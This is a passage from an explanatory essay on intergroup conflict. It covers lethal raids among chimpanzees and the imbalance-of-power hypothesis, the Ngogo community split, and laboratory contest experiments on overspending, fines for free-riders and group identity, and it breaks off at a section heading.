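Killings between chimpanzee communities involve a median of eight attackers per victim, according to *Correlates of individual participation in boundary patrols by male chimpanzees* (Massaro, Gilby and colleagues, 2022). The model's percentages are only a rough guide, because it describes average losses in large forces and ignores the chance of running away. But it clearly shows that once attackers greatly outnumber victims, doubling the ratio cuts each attacker's risk to about a quarter.

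An extra attacker therefore makes a raid safer for the others. Four attackers facing one victim would lose an average of 0.13 fighters in total, and eight would lose 0.06. One male's decision to join can thus make joining more attractive to the rest, whereas in the basic lottery contest self-interested members cut their effort when a team-mate does more. The main difficulty may be assembling enough males to start a raid. Males can still free-ride, because those who stay behind share in any land the attackers win.

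### Numbers and the decision to approach

In an experiment published in 2001, Michael Wilson, Marc Hauser and Wrangham tested whether chimpanzees take numbers into account. They played a recording of one unfamiliar male's pant-hoot, a loud long-distance call, to parties of the Kanyawara community in Uganda. Parties with at least three adult males called back in chorus and approached the loudspeaker together. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* also describes another playback experiment, in which parties with at least three adult males answered outsiders' calls and parties with fewer stayed silent. The parties were more cautious when the caller was a stranger than when he was a familiar neighbour.

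The review also cites work combining playbacks with mathematical models, which suggests that chimpanzees enter a contest when they outnumber the other side by 1.5 to 1. This doesn't quite match the three-male threshold, since two males facing one caller would already outnumber him 2 to 1. Perhaps the listeners could not tell whether the caller was alone. If they allowed for one silent companion, three males would have given them exactly 1.5 to 1.

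Chimpanzees behave similarly in real encounters, although approaching a loudspeaker is not the same as killing. At Taï in Ivory Coast and Ngogo in Uganda, patrols that approached intruders tended to be larger and include more adult males than patrols that retreated. Most encounters are exchanges of calls at a distance, and only about a quarter involve physical contact.

Mountain gorillas provide a rare comparison over time. Fights between their groups usually involve only adult males and end with minor injuries. *Observations of severe and lethal coalitionary attacks in wild mountain gorillas* reports that researchers saw gorillas attack in coalitions only after a population change had left many of them in groups with several adult males. The numbers on each side closely fitted the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, although the researchers do not know what set off the attacks.

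### What the Ngogo chimpanzees gained

Low-risk killing would spread only if it brought some benefit. The best evidence of a benefit comes from Ngogo, in Kibale National Park, home of the largest known chimpanzee community. Between 1998 and 2008, its members killed 21 chimpanzees from neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the north-east. In 2009 the community moved into that area. John Mitani, David Watts and Sylvia Amsler reported in 2010 that it had gained 6.4 square kilometres, enlarging its territory by 22%.

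In *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared births and infant deaths before and after the expansion. They started the later period eight months after the chimpanzees began using the new land, to allow for the length of a pregnancy.

| | Three years before | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
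| Infants' chance of dying before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Offspring reaching age three, for a female who lives to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

After the expansion, females were about 2.3 times as likely to give birth in a given year as before, allowing for their number and ages, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 4.0. Fewer infants were dying, so the increase cannot be due to mothers conceiving again soon after losing an infant, as chimpanzees often do. Fruit was not more plentiful either, since the share of trees bearing fruit each month was no higher than before.

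This is still a before-and-after comparison of a single community. The earlier years may have been unusually bad, in which case conditions would probably have improved without any conquest. It would also be surprising if 22% more land alone more than doubled births. Wood and colleagues suggest that the killings may also have protected infants directly, since chimpanzees from other groups often kill infants. That could explain some of the improvement in survival, but not the higher birth rate.

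The figures also show why an attacker's own losses matter so much. They imply that about 25 more infants survived to age three than in the earlier period. If 40 males had shared this gain equally, each would have had about 0.6 of an extra surviving infant, whether he had fought or not. If each male's fighting had produced one fortieth of the gain, he would have received only one fortieth of what he added, or about 0.016 of an infant. On this rough calculation, which ignores relatives and benefits after the first three years, a male gains from fighting only if he loses very little by it.

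Evidence from other sites is consistent with a benefit from territory. At Gombe in Tanzania, females had shorter gaps between births when their community's territory was larger. At Taï, infants were less likely to survive if neighbours had put their community under heavy pressure while their mothers were pregnant.

### Does human disturbance cause the killing?

Some researchers think lethal aggression between chimpanzee groups results from human impact. Wood and colleagues cite the anthropologist Brian Ferguson's 2023 book *Chimpanzees, War, and History* for this view. Artificial feeding can draw many chimpanzees to one place and make them compete, and clearing forest can push communities into each other's ranges.

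The objection applies especially to Gombe, where Jane Goodall reported one of the first series of killings about 50 years ago. A community appeared to split, and over four years males of one faction killed all six males and an adult female of the other. Science Media Centre Spain points out that people had been feeding these chimpanzees.

In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Wilson and colleagues compared 18 chimpanzee communities. They counted 152 killings, of which observers saw 58 and inferred or suspected the rest. Communities with more adult males and populations with higher density had more killings, but measures of human disturbance did not explain the differences between sites. Chimpanzees at Ngogo kill often, although their forest is fairly undisturbed and no people live along their border. At Bossou in Guinea, which is surrounded by human settlements, researchers have recorded no killings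 between groups.

Bossou is weak evidence against the human-impact view, however, because researchers there have seen no encounters with other groups. The link with population density is also ambiguous, because populations may be dense where food is plentiful or where people have destroyed the surrounding forest and crowded the remaining chimpanzees together. Density doesn't explain everything either, since killings at Taï were rare even when its population was larger. Taï chimpanzees tend to travel in larger, more stable parties, which leaves fewer lone victims.

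Researchers have also recorded killings outside Gombe and Ngogo. Martínez-Íñigo, Baas and colleagues (2021), in *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees*, describe them at Loango in Gabon. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* reports the first observed lethal encounter between communities of savannah chimpanzees, in Tanzania's Issa Valley.

The researchers' presence is a subtler form of disturbance. The chimpanzees they follow get used to people, but the neighbours often don't. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* warns that the studied community may have an unfair advantage if fear of the observers keeps neighbours from defending themselves together. This could have made the earlier Ngogo attacks more successful.

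### The split at Ngogo

The recent split of the Ngogo community helps with this last problem, because both of the resulting groups had lived with observers for years. On 24 June 2015, a party from the western part of the territory fell silent when it heard chimpanzees from the central part, then ran away while the central chimpanzees chased it. In Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'*, lead researcher Aaron Sandel said that nobody had seen anything like it there before. By 2018 the Western and Central groups were separate.

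Over the next seven years, the Western chimpanzees made 24 attacks and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants, according to *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026). Pulse Uganda's *World researchers stunned as Ugandan chimpanzees launch vicious 'civil war' in Kibaale*, citing Reuters, reports that further deaths in 2025 and 2026 have brought the confirmed total to 28. The true number may be higher, since other chimpanzees disappeared without a clear cause.

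So killing does not require that neighbours fear observers. But the split does not rule out other human influences. Sandel's possible causes of the split include the community's great size, competition for food and mates, the deaths of five adult males and a female in 2014, a change of alpha male and a respiratory epidemic. Human activity can contribute to disease, so it can disturb a community even when the forest is undisturbed.

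The Western group was the smaller of the two, according to ScienceBlog's *Chimpanzee Civil War Rewrites What We Know About Violence*. Its attacks are still consistent with the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which concerns the numbers present at an attack. Antena 3's *Cea mai mare comunitate de cimpanzei din lume* reports that in the first killing, five adult Western males attacked one young male, Errol. A small community whose males stay together can repeatedly outnumber members of a larger but more scattered one. Sandel thinks the Western chimpanzees owe their advantage to their early cohesion. Most of the known victims were infants, who could not fight back.

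### Who takes the risk on patrol

Males contribute unequally to patrols, even though attackers face little risk. At Ngogo, males joined an average of 33% of the patrols they could have joined over 20 years. Males with more offspring and higher rank patrolled more, as expected if they had more to gain, but some with no offspring also took part often. Kinship is unlikely to be the main reason, because Ngogo males are only slightly more closely related to each other than to the males they compete with. Watts saw no sign that males who patrolled punished those who stayed behind.

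In *Group augmentation, collective action, and territorial boundary patrols by male chimpanzees*, Langergraber, Watts and colleagues (2017) explain patrolling partly by group augmentation, the idea that individuals benefit from belonging to a larger and safer group. Males can live for more than 50 years and never change community, so a young male who patrols may benefit for decades. They argue that a free-rider also suffers if the group fails to grow.

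Group augmentation raises the value of a safe territory to each male, but he is still tempted to leave patrolling to others. A free-rider bears only his own share of the harm he causes, which a self-interested player in the lottery contest already takes into account. Group augmentation can therefore explain patrolling without altruism if one male's contribution makes enough difference, or if patrolling takes little enough effort and risk.

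Massaro and colleagues studied 180 patrols by 23 males at Gombe between 1978 and 2007. On average, males joined 74.5% of them, and those present at the start stayed for nearly the whole patrol. Current and former alpha males joined 75%, compared with 70% for other males, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers left one male out of the main analysis because an injury had effectively castrated him, but he joined 78% of patrols. He had no prospect of offspring to defend, so his own reproductive gain cannot explain his participation, though he did share in the safety and food.

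The difference between 74.5% participation at Gombe and 33% at Ngogo resembles the effect of group size in contests, where each member of a larger group tends to do less. Lower individual participation need not make patrols smaller, however. Gombe's study community typically had 11 adult males, so a normal patrol included about eight. If Ngogo had 37 males, the highest figure in the 2014 comparison, a third of them would make a patrol of 12.

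Massaro and colleagues conclude that males may have little temptation to free-ride. The males did spend less time feeding on patrol, a median of 6.5 minutes an hour compared with 17.2 on other visits to the edge of their range. But they may also find food or females there, and 26% of patrols took place on the same day as a hunt. Once a party is deep in the borderlands, leaving the group is probably more dangerous than staying with it.

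Even if nearly every chimpanzee joins a patrol, some could still free-ride within it, because some attack first while others tend to hang back. Social ties may help limit this free-riding. Ngogo males were more likely to patrol with maternal brothers and grooming partners, and at Taï both sexes were more likely to join encounters alongside maternal relatives or close companions.

Young vervet monkeys also seem to adjust to the danger. Clarke, Bonnell and colleagues (2025), in *Social induction and the developmental trajectory of participation in intergroup conflict*, recorded 3,350 aggressive encounters between groups in South Africa. Young animals took part in about 79% of them and were more likely to join when more of their group did. But only 1.4% of their participation involved physical contact, and 76% involved no aggression. Those that took part were more likely to be groomed during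 the encounter, which may reward joining. Researchers have not reported such a reward from chimpanzee patrols.

### From raids to human battles

Chimpanzee killings resemble human ambushes more than battles. A 2006 calculation for nine chimpanzee communities put deaths from attacks between groups at 69 to 287 per 100,000 individuals a year, similar to rates in human subsistence societies. Humans and chimpanzees may have inherited this kind of violence from a common ancestor or developed it separately. Dunn (2026) reports in *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?* that Mitani, who has studied the Ngogo chimpanzees since 1995, does not share the common view that their behaviour resembles human conflict.

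Bonobos are a further reason for caution, since they are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. The 2014 comparison included only one suspected killing by bonobos. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* describes the first documented infant death during an encounter between bonobo groups, after five females and a male attacked a mother from the other group and separated her from her infant. This single event did not follow the chimpanzee pattern. One explanation for the difference is that more reliable food lets bonobos travel in larger mixed parties, so one side seldom has an overwhelming advantage.

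The hypothesis may explain why people ambush a lone enemy, but not why they march against an army of similar size. In Lanchester's model, a fight to the finish between equal sides kills everyone. Choi and Bowles assume that evenly matched groups avoid war for much the same reason, yet people have fought many such battles. Some of these may result from misjudging the enemy's strength. Armies can also punish deserters and reward bravery, but Watts doubts that chimpanzees have collectively agreed norms to enforce. Human weapons make even raids less safe, because a lone defender with a bow can kill one of the attackers before they reach him.

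The difference between raids and battles also affects how to interpret estimates of ancestral war deaths. A high death rate could come from battles in which fighters risked their lives for their group, or from ambushes in which attackers were rarely hurt or killed. Only battles would create strong selection against fighters within their own group, which is the problem Choi and Bowles's model was built to solve. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to know how often attackers died, but they can rarely tell from skeletons which side started the fight.

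## How much groups overspend in the laboratory

Skeletons rarely show what each fighter risked, but researchers can record every contribution in a laboratory contest. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues reported the standard example in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (2010), and their 2007 working paper on the same experiment gives the spending in each kind of contest.

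At the University of Nottingham, 211 undergraduates at separate computers played 20 rounds of a team contest, always with the same team-mates and opponents. In each round everyone received 1,000 points, spent as many as they liked on "contest tokens" for their side, and kept the rest. They then saw what each team-mate had spent and how much the rivals had spent in total. A lottery wheel, divided in proportion to the two sides' tokens, picked the winner, and each member of the winning side received another 1,000 points.

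Students played one against one, one against four, or four against four. In a second four-against-four version, team-mates could fine one another. The prize was a public good, so Nash equilibrium spending was 250 points a side in every version.

| Contest | Side | Average spending in the last five rounds | Multiple of the Nash level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | Each player | 448 | 1.8 |
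| One against four | Single player | 347 | 1.4 |
| One against four | Team | 612 | 2.4 |
| Four against four | Each team | 642 | 2.6 |
| Four against four, with fines | Each team | 1,530 | 6.1 |

Teams that faced other teams and had no fines spent about 1,250 points in the first ten rounds, five times the Nash level. This exceeds the coordinated level of 1,000, which is what a team acting as one would spend, so both teams would have been better off spending less. By the last five rounds, their spending had fallen to 2.57 times the Nash level, well below the coordinated level.

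Over the whole experiment, teams facing teams spent twice as much as single players facing each other, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). In the last five rounds, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant, but with only eight pairs of teams, the test could easily have missed a real difference. When one player faced a team of four, the team still clearly outspent its opponent at the end.

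Some members still free-rode on their teammates. In the last quarter of the four-against-four contests without fines, the lowest contributor in a team spent on average 12% as much as the highest. Members also tended to keep their rank over time, so a few committed members did much of the overspending.

### Fines for free-riders

In the version with fines, members could pay to fine their team-mates after seeing what each had just contributed. Each point spent on a fine normally took three points from its target. Members spent about 40 points a round on fines and did not stop as the end approached. If everyone were self-interested, nobody would pay for a fine in the last round, because there would be no later behaviour to influence, and the same reasoning would then rule out fines in every earlier round. The members who contributed most imposed most of the fines, and those who contributed least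 received most of them.

Fines kept spending high throughout and made contributions within teams more even, with the lowest contributor giving 52% as much as the highest. Sheremeta puts spending at up to nine times the Nash level, which is right only if the figure includes the fines. In the last five rounds, tokens alone came to 6.1 times the Nash level, and tokens and fines together came to 8.7 times.

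This surprised Abbink and colleagues, because fines tend to make groups richer in public-goods experiments. Each point contributed in those experiments produces more than one point for the group, so forcing free-riders to contribute raises the total. In a contest, extra contributions only shift the odds of winning. When both teams are spending 1,530, one more token costs a team 1 point, raises its expected winnings by 0.65 and lowers the rivals' by the same amount. In the last five rounds, the two teams together used up about 4,350 points a round on tokens and fines for a prize worth 4,000, so they would have earned more if there had been no prize and everyone had kept their points.

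A fine can still benefit the person who imposes it. When a team-mate buys an extra token, each member gains a quarter of that 0.65, or 0.16 points, but only the team-mate pays for the token. A player who spends one point on a fine therefore recovers it if the fine makes the target spend about six more points over the remaining rounds. If players expect fines to work, self-interest could explain some of the fining in early rounds. It cannot explain fines in the last round, where anger at free-riders is a more likely reason.

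Fines may also help a team whose rivals have none. Sheremeta cites a 2011 experiment by Lauri Sääksvuori and colleagues in which groups that could punish their members outperformed groups that could not. But when both teams fine their free-riders, the teams again face the prisoner's dilemma between groups.

### Overspending without a team

Single players also overspend, even though they have no team-mates to be loyal to. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, collected 30 experiments on lottery contests between individuals. The median excess over the Nash level was 72%, and 28 of the 30 found a statistically significant excess, ranging from 10% to 256%. The single players in Nottingham who faced each other were fairly typical, with an excess of 79% in the last rounds.

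Mistakes are one possible cause of overspending. If a confused player picks any amount up to her endowment, giving her more points should raise her average spending. Sheremeta tested this by having four people compete for a prize of 120, for which the Nash level is 22.5 each. They spent an average of 29.3 with an endowment of 60 and 21.0 with an endowment of 40. Completely random choices would have averaged 30 and 20. Sheremeta warns that a larger endowment also makes people richer, which may make them more willing to spend.

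Excess spending also grows with the number of contestants, as models of mistakes predict. In an experiment by Wooyoung Lim and colleagues, it was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, re-examined the data from the 30 experiments. They report that earlier analyses found the same link with the number of contestants, and that overspending first rose and then fell as endowments grew relative to the prize. Purely random choice would not produce that fall.

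Teams can overspend because members guess wrongly what their team-mates will contribute. A member who expects the other three to contribute nothing should spend up to 250 points herself, and if all four expect this, the team spends up to 1,000. This could account for some of the heavy early spending in Nottingham, but the players saw one another's contributions after every round, so their guesses should have improved with time. Wrong guesses about a rival cannot explain overspending by single players in a two-person contest, because a self-interested player should never spend more than the Nash level, whatever she expects the rival to do.

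Another explanation is that people enjoy winning. After 30 rounds of a contest for 120 points, Sheremeta asked participants to bid for a prize of zero and told them they would have to pay whatever they bid. More than 40% still bid something, and these people had tended to spend more when the prize was real, though the correlation was modest (0.31). Enjoyment of winning could explain these bids, but so could confusion, since someone who misunderstands the contest may also bid for a worthless prize.

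### How much altruism or spite would it take?

In Konrad and Morath's formula, a team of four spends 1 + 3a + 4s times the Nash level, where a is altruism towards each team-mate and s is spite towards each rival. Setting this equal to 2.57, the figure for the last five rounds without fines, gives

a = 1.57/3 ≈ **0.52** if there is no spite, or

s = 1.57/4 ≈ **0.39** if there is no altruism.

With a weight of 0.52, a member would give up one point whenever her team-mates gained more than about two points in total. That is a lot of concern for anonymous strangers, though not absurd. Members would have to value each team-mate's payoff slightly more than their own to spend 4.09 times the Nash level, the average over all 20 rounds. Spending under the threat of fines reveals little about either weight, because members may spend only to avoid punishment.

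Selection on relative payoff predicts an excess of only 14% in groups of four, which implies weights of about 0.05 for altruism alone or 0.04 for spite alone. The weights from Nottingham are eleven times as large. For two individuals, the same theory predicts spending of 500 points each, close to the average of about 510 that single players spent against each other over the experiment. But it predicts that a team will spend 286 points, far less than a single player, and teams actually spent more than single players.

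These weights are too high if some of the excess comes from motives that single players share. Suppose everyone gets the same extra pleasure from winning. Late spending of 448 in the contests between individuals implies that this pleasure is worth about 790 points. The pleasure alone would make a team of four spend 448 too, which leaves 194 points of the team's spending to explain. An altruism weight of 0.26 would explain them, or 0.14 if members also care about their team-mates' pleasure in winning. A spite weight of 0.26 towards each rival would also explain them, but then spite would cause some of the single players' overspending too, and the pleasure of winning would be worth only about 530 points.

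Both combinations exactly fit the two contests between equal sides. Their predictions differ when one player faces a team of four, because the single player has four rivals to hurt and no team-mates to help.

| | Single player | Team of four |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from pleasure in winning and in-group altruism | 433 | 622 |
| Predicted from pleasure in winning and spite towards each rival | 622 | 433 |
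| Actual spending, last five rounds | 347 | 612 |

The altruism version predicts the team's spending closely and the single player's somewhat too high, while the spite version predicts the wrong order. Abbink and colleagues found no significant difference in how much single players or teams spent against different kinds of opponent. This result also makes it unlikely that hostility grows with the number of rivals.

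This comparison does not rule out other explanations. People may resent the other side as a unit, however many members it has, or enjoy winning more as part of a team. Mistakes could also produce the pattern, because the contributions of four error-prone people add up. But random play alone probably doesn't explain it, because opponents in the contests between individuals ended up spending similar amounts and adjusted to each other's previous choices.

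### Do cooperative people fight harder?

In a follow-up study, *Parochial altruism in inter-group conflicts*, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) measured cooperativeness separately. Before the contest, 128 students in Barcelona played a single two-person prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating benefited the other player at one's own expense. Almost half cooperated if their partner did, 3% always cooperated, and 47% never did.

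The students then played 20 rounds in fixed teams of four. The winning team split a prize of 2,000 units equally, so each member received 500. The Nash level was 125 units per team and the coordinated level was 500. If members care only about how far their team finishes ahead of the other (a = 1 and s = 1), the formula gives 1,000 per team. Without fines, spending began near 1,000 per team and fell to about the coordinated level of 500. In the version with fines, each unit spent on a fine this time took ten units from its target, and the two teams together spent more on the contest, on average, than the prize was worth.

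Students who had cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma spent more on the contest than those who had not, although the difference was statistically significant only without fines (p = 0.035, compared with p = 0.144 with fines). General hostility therefore seems an unlikely motive for the heaviest spenders. Equal concern for everyone does not explain their spending either, since it would lead them to spend nothing. The cooperative students may have extended their cooperation only to their team, although later experiments have given mixed results on whether cooperative people are more parochial.

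Abbink and colleagues also argue that their results show hostility to the other team. Members punished low contributors even when spending was already too high to benefit their own team, which, they write, "can only be explained with out-group hostility". But a self-interested punisher can gain from a team-mate's extra spending even when the team as a whole loses, and someone angry at free-riders may not be thinking about the other team. The spending at the end of the contests without fines doesn't require hostility either, because full altruism towards team-mates gives the same 500 units. The higher spending at the start is better evidence of hostility, but inexperienced players also make the most mistakes then.

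The overspending is well established. Sheremeta's review of group contests lists eleven further papers that replicate it, and Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, also describes effort above the Nash level as a common finding. There is less evidence of hostility. According to Sheremeta, most studies find altruism towards the in-group, but fewer find hostile behaviour towards outsiders.

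## What group identity adds to conflict spending

The students in Nottingham and Barcelona competed alongside anonymous strangers, so they had little basis for loyalty to their team. Psychologists have found that people can favour their own group even when it is defined by only a label. In 1971, Henri Tajfel and colleagues published experiments with what psychologists now call minimal groups. The experimenter sorts people at random or by something trivial, and gives each group a label such as "red" or "blue". Members have no social ties to one another, but Goette, Huffman and Meier (2012), in *The Impact of Social Ties on Group Interactions*, report a large body of evidence that they are still more willing to help those who share their label. Tajfel and John Turner's social identity theory of 1979 assumes that people identify even with arbitrary labels.

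Psychologists usually design these experiments so that favouring one's own group costs nothing. People who favour their group when sharing rewards therefore do not necessarily spend more in a contest, where fighting for the group has a cost.

### How a label could raise effort

A group label might make members care more about each other's payoffs, which would mean a higher altruism weight a in Konrad and Morath's formula. Sheremeta describes a strong group identity as blurring the line between personal and group welfare. In a group of three, raising a by 0.1 increases the group's spending by 20% of the Nash level. If the label instead creates hostility, it raises the spite weight s, and each increase of 0.1 in s adds 30% of the Nash level.

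A group label might also make members value winning for its own sake. In *Competition and Conflict Between Organizational Groups* (Goette, Huffman and colleagues, 2016), workers who identify with a team help it because its success affects how they see themselves. If each member values victory at an extra w on top of the prize Q, a group of otherwise self-interested people spends (Q + w)/4.

Finally, a label might change what members expect from others. In a lottery contest, this alone cannot explain why self-interested people would spend more. A self-interested member who expects more from her team-mates should contribute less, and no belief about the rivals would make her want her group to spend more than the Nash level. Expecting more from team-mates raises effort only among people who like to match them, or in contests where a group's performance depends on its lowest contribution.

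### Colours and race in the same contest

*Identity and Group Conflict* (Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam, 2016) tested the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between an identity, which gives people a strong sense of belonging, and a classification, such as shoe size, which only sorts them. Sen argued that drawing attention to an identity can escalate conflict, but that drawing attention to a classification will not unless it becomes important. For example, if a dictator decided to kill everyone born at a certain hour, birth hour would soon matter a great deal.

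At the University of East Anglia, 216 students played 20 rounds of a lottery contest in fixed groups of three. Each student received 60 units a round, and each member of the winning group received another 40. The Nash level of spending was therefore 10 units per group, and the coordinated level was 30. After each round, students saw the two groups' totals but not individual contributions.

Every contest matched three white students against three East Asian students, so racial make-up cannot explain the differences between conditions. The conditions differed only in the instructions. In the baseline, students read about "your group" and the group it was matched with. In the colour condition, they also read that everyone in their group had the same colour code, green or blue, and that everyone in the rival group had the other colour. In the race condition, they read that their group was all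 of one race and their rivals all of another.

| | Baseline | Colour | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spending per group | 34.9 | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| Multiple of the Nash level | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Choices to contribute nothing | 24% | 26% | 17% |
| Average contribution, women | 11.7 | 14.2 | 18.3 |
| Average contribution, men | 11.5 | 11.3 | 12.4 |

Spending was 32% higher in the race condition than in the baseline. Students contributed more often, and gave 20% more when they did. The evidence for the 32% increase is weak (p = 0.083) because each condition had only 12 pairs of groups, although an analysis of individual contributions gives a somewhat clearer result. Spending was 9% higher with colours, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.326).

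Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that their results support Sen. But Sen's distinction implies that race should raise spending more than colour does, and they found no statistically significant difference when they compared individual contributions in those two conditions directly. The colour condition is also an imperfect test of minimal groups. Students in the baseline already belonged to a team with a rival, so the condition shows only that adding a colour has little further effect on spending.

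In both racial groups, almost all of the increase came from women. The researchers had hypothesized about differences between races, not sexes, so this finding needs a replication, as they also suggest. They think women may compete harder in a laboratory because nobody can get physically hurt.

Konrad and Morath's formula gives the change in motives needed to explain the additional 11 units, whatever caused the high baseline spending. The weight members put on caring about each team-mate would have to rise by 0.56, or the weight on disliking each rival by 0.37. If the increase came only from the pleasure of winning, revealing race would have made victory worth about 45 units more to each member, which is more than the prize itself. That seems a lot for one added piece of information, so a mixture of motives may be more likely.

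Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate these motives. They note that identity raised contributions by only 8% and 26% in two earlier public-goods experiments, and suggest that hostility to the rivals might explain the larger increase in their contest. The comparison is loose because those experiments used different games and identities. If hostility had grown, students in the race condition might also have reacted more strongly when their rivals spent more, but their reactions did not differ significantly from those in the baseline.

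In another contest experiment, reported in *Identity, Communication, and Conflict*, Bhaumik, Chowdhury and colleagues found that drawing attention to immigrant identity did not increase conflict on average. Real identities therefore don't automatically raise spending. Possible explanations include that immigrants may not see one another as a single group, or that the participants may not have associated the identity with rivalry.

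### Platoons assigned by chance

Real groups are difficult to study because their members often chose each other or differ from outsiders in other ways. Muzafer Sherif and colleagues avoided this problem in a study published in 1961 by randomly dividing boys at a summer camp into groups. The boys first took part in group activities. They then competed in a series of contests and became hostile to the other group. But the study doesn't show how much of the hostility came from belonging to a group and how much from competing.

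The Swiss Army made it possible to separate the two because it randomly assigns new officers to platoons for four weeks of training. Platoon members spend the working day together. About half of the officers also spent off-duty time with platoon-mates at least twice a week, while a quarter did so with members of other platoons. The experiments ran in the third week. Officers chose anonymously and learned the results by post after the platoons had broken up, so they had no reason to fear retaliation.

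In the main game, two officers each received 20 points and decided whether to keep them or pass them all to the other. Passing doubled the points, so if both passed, each ended up with 40, but each could always earn more by keeping his own.

Goette, Huffman and Meier compared 228 officers grouped by platoon with 230 grouped by the last digit of their social security number, which is random. Officers favoured their own group in both cases, and more strongly when it was their platoon. A second experiment let an uninvolved officer pay to take points from one of the two players. In the number groups, officers punished members of their own group less than outsiders for keeping the points. In the platoons, they punished platoon-mates and outsiders equally, but were harsher when the victim was a platoon-mate. Social ties therefore changed the kind of favouritism as well as its strength.

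Goette, Huffman and colleagues added competition between platoons in *Competition Between Organizational Groups* (2012). Their working paper, *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment* (2010), describes experiments with 525 officers. Some of them played for a bonus of 20 points, which went to each member of the platoon with the highest average payoff in the game. A selfish player still could not gain by passing, because he gave up 20 points and could win at most 20.

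| | No competition | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with own platoon | 18 percentage points | 36 percentage points |
| Extra cooperation officers expected within their own platoon | 18 percentage points | 31 percentage points |
| Extra deductions for an outsider who kept his points | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Extra deductions for an outsider who passed his points | −0.1 | 2.9 |

The last two rows compare outsiders with members of the punisher's own platoon, in cases where the other player had passed his points. A punisher could make as many as ten deductions, each of which took one point from him and three from the target. Officers punished selfishness but did not punish people for belonging to another platoon when there was no competition, whereas with competition they also punished outsiders who had cooperated.

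Goette and colleagues take the rise in cooperation as evidence that competition changed how officers felt about their platoon. But an officer whose feelings stayed the same would also have had more reason to cooperate, because passing points now helped his whole platoon towards the bonus. Platoons had about 21 members, so if one officer's cooperation raised his platoon's chance of winning by five percentage points, the other 20 would gain an expected 20 points in total, on top of what his partner gained.

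The punishment is harder to explain this way. The experimenters calculated the bonus before any deductions, so punishing outsiders could not help the punisher's platoon win. The punishment is therefore better evidence that competition created hostility. Officers were no less cooperative towards outsiders than before, so an experiment that measured only cooperation would have missed the hostility.

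Officers also expected more cooperation within platoons when there was competition. Some may have cooperated because they expected their platoon-mates to do the same. Others may have first decided to cooperate and then assumed that their platoon-mates felt as they did.

The platoon experiments show that identity can affect men too, since all the officers in the comparison with number groups were men. The men in the East Anglia contests may have responded less because the information about race meant little to them, or because spending in a contest differs from helping one person.

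### People who share part of an identity

Rivals often have something in common, such as a profession or a language. Houf and Schwieren (2026), in *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy*, studied how people treat others who share only part of their identity. In an online study, 376 participants from two German universities each chose between a painting by Klee and one by Kandinsky. They then completed a short task in small groups whose members attended the same university and session and had chosen the same artist.

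Next, each participant distributed 60 coins, worth ten cents each, among other people. For each coin, the participant picked a recipient, rolled a die at home and followed a rule that sometimes gave the coin to somebody else. Nobody else could see the choice or the roll, so participants could cheat without risk. Honest play would give every recipient the same number of coins on average, so a large surplus for one's own group reveals favouritism.

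Participants favoured their own group in every condition. In the second half of one condition, they could also give to someone who shared their university and their choice of artist but had attended a different session. The participants' own group received 17.8% more coins than honest play would produce, while that person received 2.9% fewer and complete outsiders received 14.9% fewer. People who shared only the university or only the choice of artist received about 11% fewer, much like complete outsiders.

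Houf and Schwieren suggest that similarity makes a difference only above a threshold, and that one shared characteristic is not enough to reach it. The evidence for this is weak, because they found no statistically significant differences in their regression among the four kinds of partly similar people they tested (p = 0.448). With around 60 participants per condition and a noisy die-rolling task, the experiment could easily have missed such differences.

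Familiarity may matter too. When the partly similar group was present from the start, participants gave it 8% fewer coins in the first 30 rounds than honest play would produce. After rereading the instructions, they gave it only 1% fewer in the next 30. People may therefore divide others more sharply into "us" and "them" in a short experiment than they would with more time.

These results concern very small gifts that cost the giver nothing. A surplus of 17.8% amounts to less than two extra coins over 30 rounds. It is still unknown whether people would spend less in a contest against rivals who share part of their identity.

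### Identity in giving and in fighting

The evidence that group identity affects giving is stronger than the evidence that it affects contest spending. Labels alone produce favouritism when people divide rewards or decide whether to cooperate. In contests, revealing race seems to have raised spending in one experiment, but colours had no clear effect and immigrant identity had no overall effect.

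A label may add little to conflict spending because a contest already gives people a team and an opponent. In the Swiss experiments, a small bonus doubled people's favouritism towards their own platoon. The groups in East Anglia were already spending more than the coordinated level before they learned anything about race or colour.

It is also hard to tell why identity raises spending when it does. According to *In-Group Versus Out-Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict* (2025), earlier contest experiments on identity did not try to separate the effects of people's feelings about their own group from the effects of their feelings about the other group. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest testing identity in contests between individuals. If revealing an opponent's race raised spending there, the reason could not be concern for team-mates, but it could still be hostility or the pleasure of winning.

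Outside the laboratory, conflict may also strengthen the identities that seem to cause it, so a strong identity among people who have fought for years is weak evidence that identity started the fighting. Chowdhury (2021) lists this two-way influence among the questions that need more research in a survey of the economics of identity and conflict.

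## Whether people want to help their own group or harm the other

Contest spending alone cannot show whether people are altruistic or spiteful, and measuring their generosity beforehand doesn't solve the problem. In Abbink and colleagues' team contests, students who had cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma spent more. But Corr, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues (2015), in *An experiment on individual 'parochial altruism'*, point out that the prize in such a contest is a kind of public good. People who usually contribute to public goods will probably contribute to this one, whether or not they dislike the other team.

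### Adding a harmless way to help

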